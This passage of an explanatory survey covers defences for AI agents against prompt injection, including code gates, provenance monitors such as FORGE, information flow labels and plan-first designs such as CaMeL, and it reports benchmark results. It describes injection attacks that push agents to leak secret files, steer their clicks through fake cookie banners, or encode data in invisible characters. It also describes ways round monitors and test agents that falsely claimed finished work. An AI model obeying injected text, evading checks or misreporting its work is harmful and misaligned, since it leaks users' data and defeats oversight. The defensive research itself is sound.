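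One study used four checks, called gates, written in ordinary code. Before a change goes through, a gate reads the current records and tests the proposed call against one rule, such as whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, adding the gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. Blocking a forbidden cancellation helps because it keeps the database correct, and the agent can still explain the refusal.

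The gain came mainly from tasks in which a gate intervened, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other tasks, it rose by five points, which may be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates solved it in all 16 attempts, and no version without them solved it more than once in 16. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

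Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on airline and retail tasks with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Without gates, agents made a change that the task did not allow in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Im compared these runs with runs using three increasingly strict gates. The mildest only recorded an objection to a change. The second sent the objection back to the agent for up to two corrections, then let the change through even if the objection remained. The strictest blocked the change if the objection remained. Even the strictest gate produced no statistically significant reduction in forbidden changes.

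The two studies used very different gates. Im's gate was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which judged whether the conversation supported the proposed change. It could not query the database. It read a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut off after 800 characters. If the digest was still too long, it read only the last eight messages.

In one retail conversation, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to a pending order. The word "pending" came 950 characters into the tool's result and never reached the gate. The gate rejected the change five times, and the conversation ended without the change being made. In another conversation, the digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Im confirmed the fault in these two conversations but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains. The fault would do the most harm in retail, where 59% of tool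 results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% for the airline.

The studies also differ in what they could detect. Reddy and colleagues measured task success over 250 runs per condition, and 750 in the repeat. Im counted forbidden changes, with at most 150 runs per combination of model, domain and condition. In the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, Im found 11 pairs of runs in which only the ungated agent made a forbidden change, and four in which only the gated agent did. The difference is in the same direction as in the other study, but there are too few pairs to rule out chance.

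The most likely explanation is that a gate helps when it has the facts its rule depends on, and that Im's gate often lacked them. Neither study ran both kinds of gate on the same agent, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from using code instead of a model, and how much from reading the database instead of a digest. A gate written in code can still block the wrong calls, because it repeats any error in its rule every time. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42.

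The two studies largely agree on retail. Im found few forbidden changes to prevent, and when Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight retail tasks, the number of successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37. The retail tools already reject many forbidden requests, so a gate mostly duplicates their checks and adds errors of its own. If the shop's refund tool rejected refunds larger than the amount owed to the customer, Lena's second request would fail without a separate monitor.

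## How can a check take account of where data came from?

Some rules depend on where the information in a call came from, rather than on facts a monitor can look up in a database, such as the amount a shop owes on an order. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary, and the agent requests `send_email` with an address and some text. If the text is based only on public material, sending it does no harm. But if an injection in the document has led the agent to open a confidential file, the same kind of request may send the file's contents to an attacker. A check that examines only the address and the text often can't tell these cases apart, because the agent may have paraphrased or encoded the confidential information.

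Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that the monitor also needs the action's provenance, the record of which earlier inputs and events may have influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' behaviour, similarly concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone".

### Labels that travel with data

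This idea comes from information flow control, an older technique that labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go. A confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. When an agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. A summary of a public web page and a secret memo is therefore secret, and it is also untrusted if a stranger could have written the page.

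*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses a finer confidentiality label that lists the people who may read the data. A summary of two files gets the intersection of their lists. If Maya, Tom and Ana may read one file, and Maya, Tom and Raj may read the other, only Maya and Tom may read the summary. An integrity label can similarly list everyone who may have written the data. Combining two files then gives the union of their lists, since anyone on either list could have influenced the result.

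The Microsoft researchers build their policies from two rules. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced the agent's decision was trusted. The second lets the agent send data only if every recipient may read it. Under the second rule, an injection can still make the agent send data, but only to people already allowed to read it, which limits the harm. A company can require outgoing email to satisfy both rules or either one. If either is enough, Maya can deliberately send a confidential file to an outsider, but a hostile web page can't make her assistant do so.

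### FORGE: a graph of what influenced what

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a monitor that works out such labels from an event graph of the whole run. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and arrows run from each event to later events that may depend on it.

The arrows follow a relation called happens-before, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978 to order events on networks of computers. An agent's earlier events happen before its later ones. A message happens before anything its recipient does after reading it, and a tool call happens before its result. If *u* happens before *v* and *v* happens before *w*, then *u* happens before *w*.

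This matters when several agents run at once. A log sorted by time might show one agent opening a secret file a second before another agent sends an email. If no message or tool result connects the two events, the graph has no path between them, and the email does not count as secret. Even a one-line note from the first agent to the second in between would create a path and make the email count as secret.

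The vendor example produces seven events:

- *v0*: A system message sets up the agent.
- *v1*: The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document.
- *v2*: The agent calls `read_file` on the document.
- *v3*: The file system returns the document, with the injection inside.
- *v4*: The agent calls `read_file` on a sensitive internal file.
- *v5*: The file system returns its contents.
- *v6*: The agent requests an email to an outside address.

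The operator has already classed the vendor's document as untrusted and the internal file as sensitive. The policy is written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
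```

The first line taints *v3*. The agent had read *v3* when it requested the internal file, so the second line taints *v4*, then *v5*, then *v6*. The next two lines mark *v5* as holding a secret and pass that label on to *v6*. The last line applies because *v6* is tainted, holds a secret and goes to an outsider, so FORGE blocks the email and tells the agent why. FORGE allowed *v4*, so the agent could read the sensitive file, and the agent can still email its summary to a colleague.

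This rule applies only when both labels are present. If the agent had never opened the vendor's document and had mixed up two addresses, it could have emailed the sensitive file to an outsider without breaking the rule. Dropping the `Tainted` condition would prevent this mistake but would also stop users from sending secrets on purpose.

To decide whether to allow a tool call, FORGE suspends the call and finds the message in which the model requested it. It waits until the monitor's copy of the graph includes everything that led up to that message. It then collects facts about the tool and its arguments, the authenticated identity behind the request, and the relevant part of the graph. It applies the rules to these facts and derives everything that follows. If the result includes a denial, the monitor blocks the call, even if another rule allows it. If there is a permission and no denial,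 the call goes ahead. If there is neither, the monitor applies the operator's default. Datalog suits this because its evaluation always finishes and gives the same answer for the same facts.

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, whatever the model does, if two conditions hold. The first, complete mediation, requires every action to pass through FORGE. It intercepts actions by wrapping two common web request libraries and the functions that agent frameworks use to call tools, so an agent that writes directly to a network socket bypasses it. The second, faithful observation, requires the facts given to the policy to match what happened. If FORGE fails to record a message between two agents, or if nobody has marked the vendor's document as untrusted, the rule above lets the email through.

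Palumbo and colleagues regard unnecessary arrows as the safer error because they cause extra blocking. That holds for the vendor rule, but if a rule requires prior approval, an unnecessary arrow could let an unrelated approval satisfy the rule.

### How well FORGE works

The researchers tested a version of the vendor example on GPT-4.1 mini. The injected text was disguised as a compliance order to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the trials under any of three policies, and it completed a harmless summary task every time. Five trials are too few to estimate how often GPT-4.1 mini would follow the injected instructions. The small sample matters less for FORGE's result, because the agent kept trying to leak the plans. Under a policy like the one above, the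 monitor blocked all six external emails the agent requested.

The researchers ran a larger test on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o to run its ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases five times each. In every row of this table, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple prompting defence that comes with the benchmark.

| Added protection | Attack success rate | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Mean time per run |
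|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| Model selects the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE with its provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |
| FORGE with Costa and colleagues' label policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |

The label policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. The provenance policy instead applies to individual arguments. It checks whether the user requested this kind of action, and whether the address or other target came from the user or another trusted source. An agent that has read a stranger's email can therefore still send a message the user asked for, to an address the user supplied.

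Some requests, such as "delete the largest file", don't name their target. In this case, the policy identifies the file from the folder listing and requires the agent's choice to match. The policy also had to block a loophole in which an agent could delete the largest file, list the folder again, and then delete the file that had become the largest.

Under the provenance policy, the benchmark still counted 43 attacks as successful, but FORGE had blocked the attacker's actions in 33 of them. The other ten, about 0.2% of runs, came from an injection meant to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply. The monitor never checks the reply because it involves no tool call.

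The agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks was 21 percentage points lower than with prompting alone. Letting a model select the tools in advance lowered the rate by only half as much and stopped most attacks, but it offers no guarantees. Current models are harder to fool than GPT-4o, so the same loss of tasks would now bring a smaller reduction in successful attacks.

On the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, enforcement raised agents' average success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview attempted each airline and retail task four times with FORGE and four times without. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points on the airline tasks, while Gemini lost 1.5. The GPT-5.2 result supports the ten-point gain that Reddy and colleagues found in their single experiment with that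 model.

The airline gain came from the cases in which FORGE intervened. When FORGE blocked at least one of a model's actions on a task, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. When it blocked nothing, the success rate was 84.8% both with and without FORGE.

MALADE tests a rule that spans several agents. Its five agents search American drug records to judge whether a type of drug affects a particular health outcome. An agent must get a supervisor's approval before querying drug labels, and approval from an earlier session does not count. In 15 trials, agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it, because FORGE blocked each attempt until the agent had obtained approval. The system answered correctly in all 15 trials with or without FORGE. Adding FORGE raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

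Most of this extra time and cost comes from agents retrying after a refusal, because the check itself is fast. With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Average time per airline task rose by about 5%, and cost by about 4%. In the small exfiltration test, where refusals were common, average time rose from 5.3 to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

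A check can also use provenance to enforce the order of work. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor and required every edit to pass a security scan before the agent could publish its code. In one scenario, the agent writes a search feature that lets visitors insert their own commands into the database query. The code passes its tests, but FORGE blocks the agent from publishing it. The agent then runs the scan, finds the flaw, and fixes it. A scan run before the edits would not satisfy the rule, because a scan covers only the edits that have a path to it in the graph.

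A Datalog rule can call a language model. In a demonstration with the personal assistant OpenClaw, a manager asks whether Alex is free for a meeting. The first draft of the answer mentions medical appointments and stress, and a checker model flags them. The second draft gives only the times. The checker can catch disclosures that no fixed rule could list, but it can also miss a cleverly worded one, and FORGE will then enforce the wrong verdict.

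### FIDES: hiding untrusted data from the model

FORGE leaves the agent's design alone, whereas FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, changes what the model reads. It stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three recent emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The model requests the emails and receives the name `#read_emails_0`. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents, and the summary goes into another variable. The first model then calls `send_message` with the colleague's name and that variable, and the harness substitutes the summary for the variable.

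The model that chose the action and the recipient has read nothing untrusted, so the action counts as trusted. An injection in one of the emails could still spoil the summary, for instance by making it blank, but could not change who receives it.

Other tasks require the agent to learn something from the data before choosing an action. For example, the user may want a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and the policy can let the first model act on the answer. An attacker might flip the answer, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions. CaMeL, a related design, does not let tool results change the plan.

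In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. When data was hidden but the policy wasn't enforced, 21 still succeeded because the model could choose to open an untrusted variable. With the policy enforced, none succeeded once the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy deliberately allowed.

The ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four environments. Enforcing the policy on that agent cut this to 42%, and hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, raised it to 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same policy grew from 8 points to 16. Palumbo and colleagues' figure of 33.2% understates FIDES because they applied its policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, without the hidden variables that help an agent complete more tasks under the policy.

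FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails Tom only when a secret file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the email being sent learns something about the file. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially require a ban like Schneider's on sending messages after reading a file.

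### When everything ends up restricted

FORGE's graph records each model output as depending on every message in the conversation so far, so one untrusted page and one secret file are enough to label everything that follows as untrusted and secret. Researchers call this label explosion, or label creep. The monitor then refuses nearly every important action or asks a person about it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a model mixes all its inputs, so the only safe assumption at present is that each of them influenced the output.

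Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread of labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They split tasks of up to 20 tool calls among agents that kept every label they picked up, and measured the share of calls that were restricted, meaning that they introduced a secret label or ran under one. In a star-shaped group, a central agent relays messages, so it picks up labels and passes them on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, the restricted share was about five percentage points higher in the star than with direct links between agents.

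Using more agents reduced the loss, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only some of them. But the system has to monitor every direct link between agents, and if every pair of *n* agents is linked, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Even the best arrangement left many calls restricted, because a step that needs secret data takes on that data's label however the data arrives.

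More precise tracking also helps, especially for agents that use a command line, where a single command can open many files. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command line that tracks which files each command reads and combines only those files' labels. It stores the labels with the files, so the labels carry over to later sessions. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and the changes have passed a policy check. It checks network requests before sending them, because they can't be taken back afterward.

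Flowsh asks the user for approval only when the labels can't show that an action is safe. It needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task than a permissive sandbox that had to request approval for everything it could not guarantee was safe, and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line work. Its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the sandbox's on the office tasks and 9.7 points lower on the command-line benchmark. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 injection attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

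Showing users fewer permission requests can improve security as well as reduce annoyance. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts pile up.

### Releasing secrets and endorsing inputs

Some tasks require an exception even with better tracking or a better arrangement of agents. For example, Maya may want to send part of a secret report to an auditor, or have her assistant follow instructions in a supplier's manual. Declassification allows the release of chosen secret data, and endorsement lets chosen untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose.

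Declassification is risky because permission for one release may cover others. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents with limited permissions. The system ties each release to the exact content, the recipient and the versions of the sources, and allows it only once. If the agent altered the extract after Maya approved it, the agent would need a new approval. The system cannot control what the auditor then does with the extract.

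Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added endorsement to FIDES in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, that single approval covers them all. The researchers left out declassification because they thought the right decision depended too much on the situation, and had the user approve individual calls instead.

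Their agent also knows the policy and can plan around it, for example by not opening a variable it doesn't need. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, it needed 19.2 human approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Its task success rate was slightly lower, at 73.2% compared with 75.7% for FIDES. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

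Asking for nine fewer approvals also gives the user nine fewer chances to notice an attack. If item seven on the list is an injection and the user endorses the email without reading that far, the agent may carry it out as a trusted instruction. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their security results that the reviewer would catch the injection. A digital signature can help by showing who wrote the text, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that it does not show that the content is safe.

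The software can at least prevent an attacker from triggering an endorsement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for describing agents and their data flows, in which an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data led the program to make it. An untrusted web page therefore can't cause the program to mark it as trusted. Endorsement also can't make secret data public, so trusting a document never gives permission to share it.

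### Estimating what actually influenced an action

Label explosion comes from assuming that every input affected the output. Often most inputs did not, and a monitor could drop their labels if it had a way to identify them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests several ways. One is to replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. Another is to remove or alter an input and see whether the agent's actions change. A third is to trace each input's influence through the model's internal workings.

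Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that looks for the messages that influenced a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. If the new response is about as good, it can carry only the labels of those messages. The model did not see the omitted messages when it wrote the new response, so it can't have copied a secret from them.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that passes a label on when the labelled content has causally contributed to the new text, and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that records every sensitive item the agent has seen. Before each outgoing call, a separate model compares those items with the proposed output, looking for paraphrases and coded references as well as copied text. The agent can then send an email that uses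 none of the sensitive items, even though it has read them.

These methods could recover much of the lost task success, but their estimates can be wrong, and an attacker can look for wording that makes them wrong. A system that drops a label because a model detects no influence is again relying on a model's judgement. *Agent libOS* therefore uses such judgements only to block an action or refer it to someone else, and never treats them as enough to allow it.

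## Can an agent be designed so that untrusted text cannot redirect it?

FORGE checks the actions of an agent that may already have read an injection. FIDES works earlier, by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. Some agents are built entirely around this separation. They decide what to do before any model reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger an action with harmful side effects once an agent has taken it in. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their designs limits the tasks an agent can do.

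### Menus and fixed plans

The most restrictive design gives the model a fixed menu of actions. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. The model picks one and never sees the result, so an injection in the shop's data cannot reach it. But the developers have to foresee every request. A menu works poorly for an assistant that sorts files, because a model has to look at the files to find "all tax-related PDFs".

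In plan-then-execute, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, then carries them out. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan is to read the calendar and then email John's address. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the address, though it can rewrite the body of the email.

This protection weakens when the planned tools are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still cause it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The agent also loses the ability to react to what its tools return. If it answers questions from a database, it can't decide after seeing the first result that it needs another query.

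A third design sends each document to a separate model that may return only a very limited answer. For example, to collect this month's invoices, the agent asks one model per file whether the file is an invoice, then emails the files that got a yes. Text in a hostile file can make the model answer yes for that file, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. This works only if the task divides into independent pieces.

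A plan alone does not stop a model from requesting extra calls if the tools are still available. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers an agent that looks up Alice's account number and then summarises an email for her. If the agent can also fetch web pages, an injection in the email can make it request a URL containing the account number. The remedy is a "fence", in which the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could use, no later than the first untrusted read.

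Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that a fenced agent's messages reveal no more than the same plan would reveal with a model that ignored all injections. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. Raising the fence after the agent reads the email is too late, even if the agent hasn't yet opened any secret file, because its memory may already hold private data. The fence also prevents some ordinary work, such as replying to the email after reading it, because the agent no longer has the tool for sending.

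### CaMeL writes the program first

In a 2023 blog post, Simon Willison suggested a more flexible arrangement in which one model plans and another, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. FIDES uses the same split. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the idea by having the planning model write a complete program.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to send the March budget to the company's auditor, whose address is in Monday's meeting notes. In simplified form, the planner might write:

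```
notes   = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is the auditor's email address?", notes)
budget  = read_file("March budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how such a program runs:

1. The planner sees Maya's request and descriptions of the tools, but no files. The descriptions have to say what form each tool's results take, because the program must handle results that the planner will never see.
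2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the notes and stores them in a variable.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the reader, the model without tools. The reader has to answer in a form the program has fixed, such as an email address or a statement that the notes don't contain one.
4. The interpreter records that `address` came from the notes, and it keeps similar records for every other value.
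5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the recipient, the attachment and their origins against a policy.

If the notes contain white text telling the agent to forward every file in the folder, the model that reads them may well try to follow that instruction. But it can't forward the files because it has no tools, and no line of the program forwards the folder.

Suppose someone has edited the notes to replace the auditor's address with their own. The reader returns the false address, and the program runs exactly as written up to the last line, where only a policy about data can stop the email. Such a policy might require every recipient to be on a list of people allowed to read the budget. That would block the attacker, but it would also block the real auditor if nobody had added her to the list.

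### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's run stays within a program determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. If *P* is the program and *d* is the untrusted data, the agent makes the calls *P*(*d*). Because *P* is already fixed, an attacker who changes *d* cannot change the program.

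The data can still affect which calls the agent makes. Suppose Maya's program emails the auditor if the notes contain an address and asks Maya if they don't. An attacker who controls the notes can't add a third branch but can choose which of these two runs, which researchers call branch steering.

The guarantee doesn't cover the values that pass through the program either. Dongol's analysis assumes the attacker can make the reader's answer depend on anything the program gives the reader, including secrets. If the program gives the reader a supplier's email and a confidential report to use in drafting a reply, an injection in the email could put parts of the report into the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker might encode the information in invisible characters, which Maya would miss even if she checked the draft.

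The guarantees also depend on the software around the models working correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two faults that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified in CaMeL. First, the interpreter can mislabel values that depend on a branch the program did not take. For example, a program might set `urgent` to false and change it to true only if the notes mention a deadline. If they don't, the interpreter never runs the line that would have marked `urgent` as untrusted, although its value still depends on the notes. The second fault is in a loop outside the interpreter that retries failed programs, because the pattern of failures can reveal information.

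### What CaMeL costs

*Trident* (2026), which proposes an alternative to CaMeL, tested both on the AgentDojo benchmark. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 34.1% to zero, but it also cut task success without attacks from 82.5% to 42.3%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, and adding it cut task success from 86.6% to 46.4%. CaMeL's only benefit on that model was its guarantee against attacks outside the benchmark.

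CaMeL reduces task success less when it runs without data policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it this way with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a version of AgentDojo that also divides the work among several agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all worked by passing untrusted text from one agent to another.

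GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on that benchmark without CaMeL, though attackers in a large public competition broke every leading model they tried.

Most of the lost tasks failed because a result showed that the agent needed a step its program didn't contain. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, which the program then used.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

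Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to plan such an agent's actions in advance, even though each click normally depends on what is on the screen. A planner writes a single program before the agent looks at the screen, with a branch for each situation the planner can foresee.

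At each step, a model without control over the program describes the screen. A second call checks the description against a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. The program then follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each program was fallback code that went unused in a given run.

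The researchers used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Without the separation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks. With the separation, the agent completed 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's claim to retain up to 57% of a leading model's performance is based on the five-attempt figure, but the extra attempts would help a user only if there were a way to identify the successful one. The choice of planner affected the results much more than the choice of model for reading the screen, so better planners should raise these figures.

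Branch steering is a greater danger for agents that operate a screen. Nearly every program for web browsing includes a branch that closes cookie banners, so Foerster and colleagues drew a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The screen-reading model found the fake banner, and the program clicked it and opened the attacker's site. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it cannot check the meaning of a click at a pair of coordinates. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped the attack for one type of advertisement but not another. Asking a second model to confirm the click also failed when the advertisement's pixels were specially altered.

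### When the next step depends on the data

Foerster and colleagues found many computer tasks more predictable than they look. Other tasks can't be planned in advance because the user leaves part of the decision to the text the agent will read. In *Trident*'s main example, a manager has forwarded a caterer's email containing an invoice and a few requests, and the user tells the agent to do what the email asks and pay from the team account. Nobody can know which tools the agent needs until it reads the email. *Twin Agent* notes more generally that a plan made from trusted information alone cannot use what the agent learns later, unless the system allows replanning or some restricted feedback.

 

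*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require the agent to plan during the run. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and logging in may require a code from the user's email. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of four models, and no attack on it succeeded. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks on it succeeded. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve some departures from it, completed 30.0% with GPT-4o, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded.

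Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan handles badly, so CaMeL's score of zero is weak evidence of how it would do on everyday work. But AgentDojo has too few such tasks. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks that need planning during the run, while *Trident* counts 20 whose plans depend on data. On either count, a design that never changes its plan looks better on AgentDojo than it would on a busy person's inbox.

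*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares an agent that picks up new instructions to a web page that loads new code while it runs. A browser can identify the address the code came from and confine the code, but an agent usually can't do either with an instruction it finds.

### Letting a little information through

One approach, which *Twin Agent* (2026) calls restricted information flow, is to give the planner only very small amounts of information from untrusted text. In *Trident*, the planner can send the reader only questions with a fixed set of possible answers, like the yes-or-no answers in FIDES. For the caterer's email, the questions are whether there is an invoice and which of three approved suppliers sent it. Other values, such as the amount, stay in variables, hidden from the planner.

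The monitor measures, in bits, how much information reaches the planner. An answer with *k* possible values counts as log₂ *k* bits, so the first question counts as 1 bit and the second as about 1.58. A budget *β* limits the total from these answers, and another budget, *σ*, limits the information the planner gets from whether its requests succeed or fail. With everything else held fixed, an attacker who controls the untrusted text can produce at most 2^(*β*+*σ*) different runs, so if both budgets are zero, the attacker cannot change the run.

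This bound is weak at the levels real tasks need. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model, and even 24 bits allow almost 17 million different runs. The budgets in the main tests were also too high to stop anything. The protection in those tests came from hiding the text, from the policy and from the user's approvals.

The policy allows one payment of up to $5,000, to an account that the monitor takes from the company's supplier records. If the email says that the caterer's bank details have changed, a payment to the new account breaks this rule. Any other call outside the task's policy goes to the user, who can approve that exact call once unless the administrator's rules forbid it.

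The researchers compared the designs on 45 new tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. The table gives results for attacked runs, with every approval request granted as if by a careless user.

| Design | Task success, GPT-4.1 | Attack success, GPT-4.1 | Task success, Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
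| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with user approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

The fixed plan only partly explains CaMeL's low scores. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its data policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the reader failed to extract what the program needed.

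FIDES with approvals did better than Trident on Sonnet 4.5, but it requested user approval more often. In 90% of those runs, its planner read free text derived from untrusted data, after which the user's review was the only check left. Trident requested approval about once per run, and no attack on these tasks succeeded against it if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. However, Trident costs about ten cents per run with GPT-4.1, nearly four times as much as Progent.

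*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar restriction to a planner that assigns subtasks to other agents. An agent that fails must pick a reason from a fixed list, because an explanation in its own words could carry an injection. The planner then repairs the plan using a fixed set of changes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for ControlValve, an earlier defence that keeps to its initial policy, and 35.0% for an undefended system. Kaer also completed 64.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 54.3% for ControlValve. In most of the successful attacks, agents claimed to have finished their work and returned false results, which the fixed list doesn't prevent.

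These restrictions help least when the user's request leaves the agent's instructions to the untrusted text. If the user says only "do what Jane's email says", an attacker's instruction in the email looks just like the ones the user wants the agent to follow. *Trident* included three such tasks, and between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on them succeeded when the user granted every approval request. No policy can always distinguish the two kinds of instruction, so the user has to read what the agent proposes to do or give it a narrower request.

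## Where must checks sit so that every action meets one?

A check can stop only the actions that reach it, so guarantees like FORGE's depend on every action passing through a check. This is fairly easy to arrange for an agent with three narrow tools but much harder for a coding agent with a command line, because a single command can start programs that open hundreds of files and connect to other computers.

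Suppose Maya's company gives her assistant a tool for running scripts so it can tidy spreadsheets. The model requests `run_script("tidy_budget.py")`, and the monitor in the harness approves the call. The script then opens files and perhaps a network connection, but the monitor doesn't check these steps because they aren't tool calls.

### What information each position provides

A check usually sits in the harness, in a gateway or in the kernel. A check in the harness runs before each tool call. A gateway is a separate program between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs when a program tries to open a file, make a network connection or start another program. Programs need the kernel for all of these, so a check there can cover scripts as well as tool calls.

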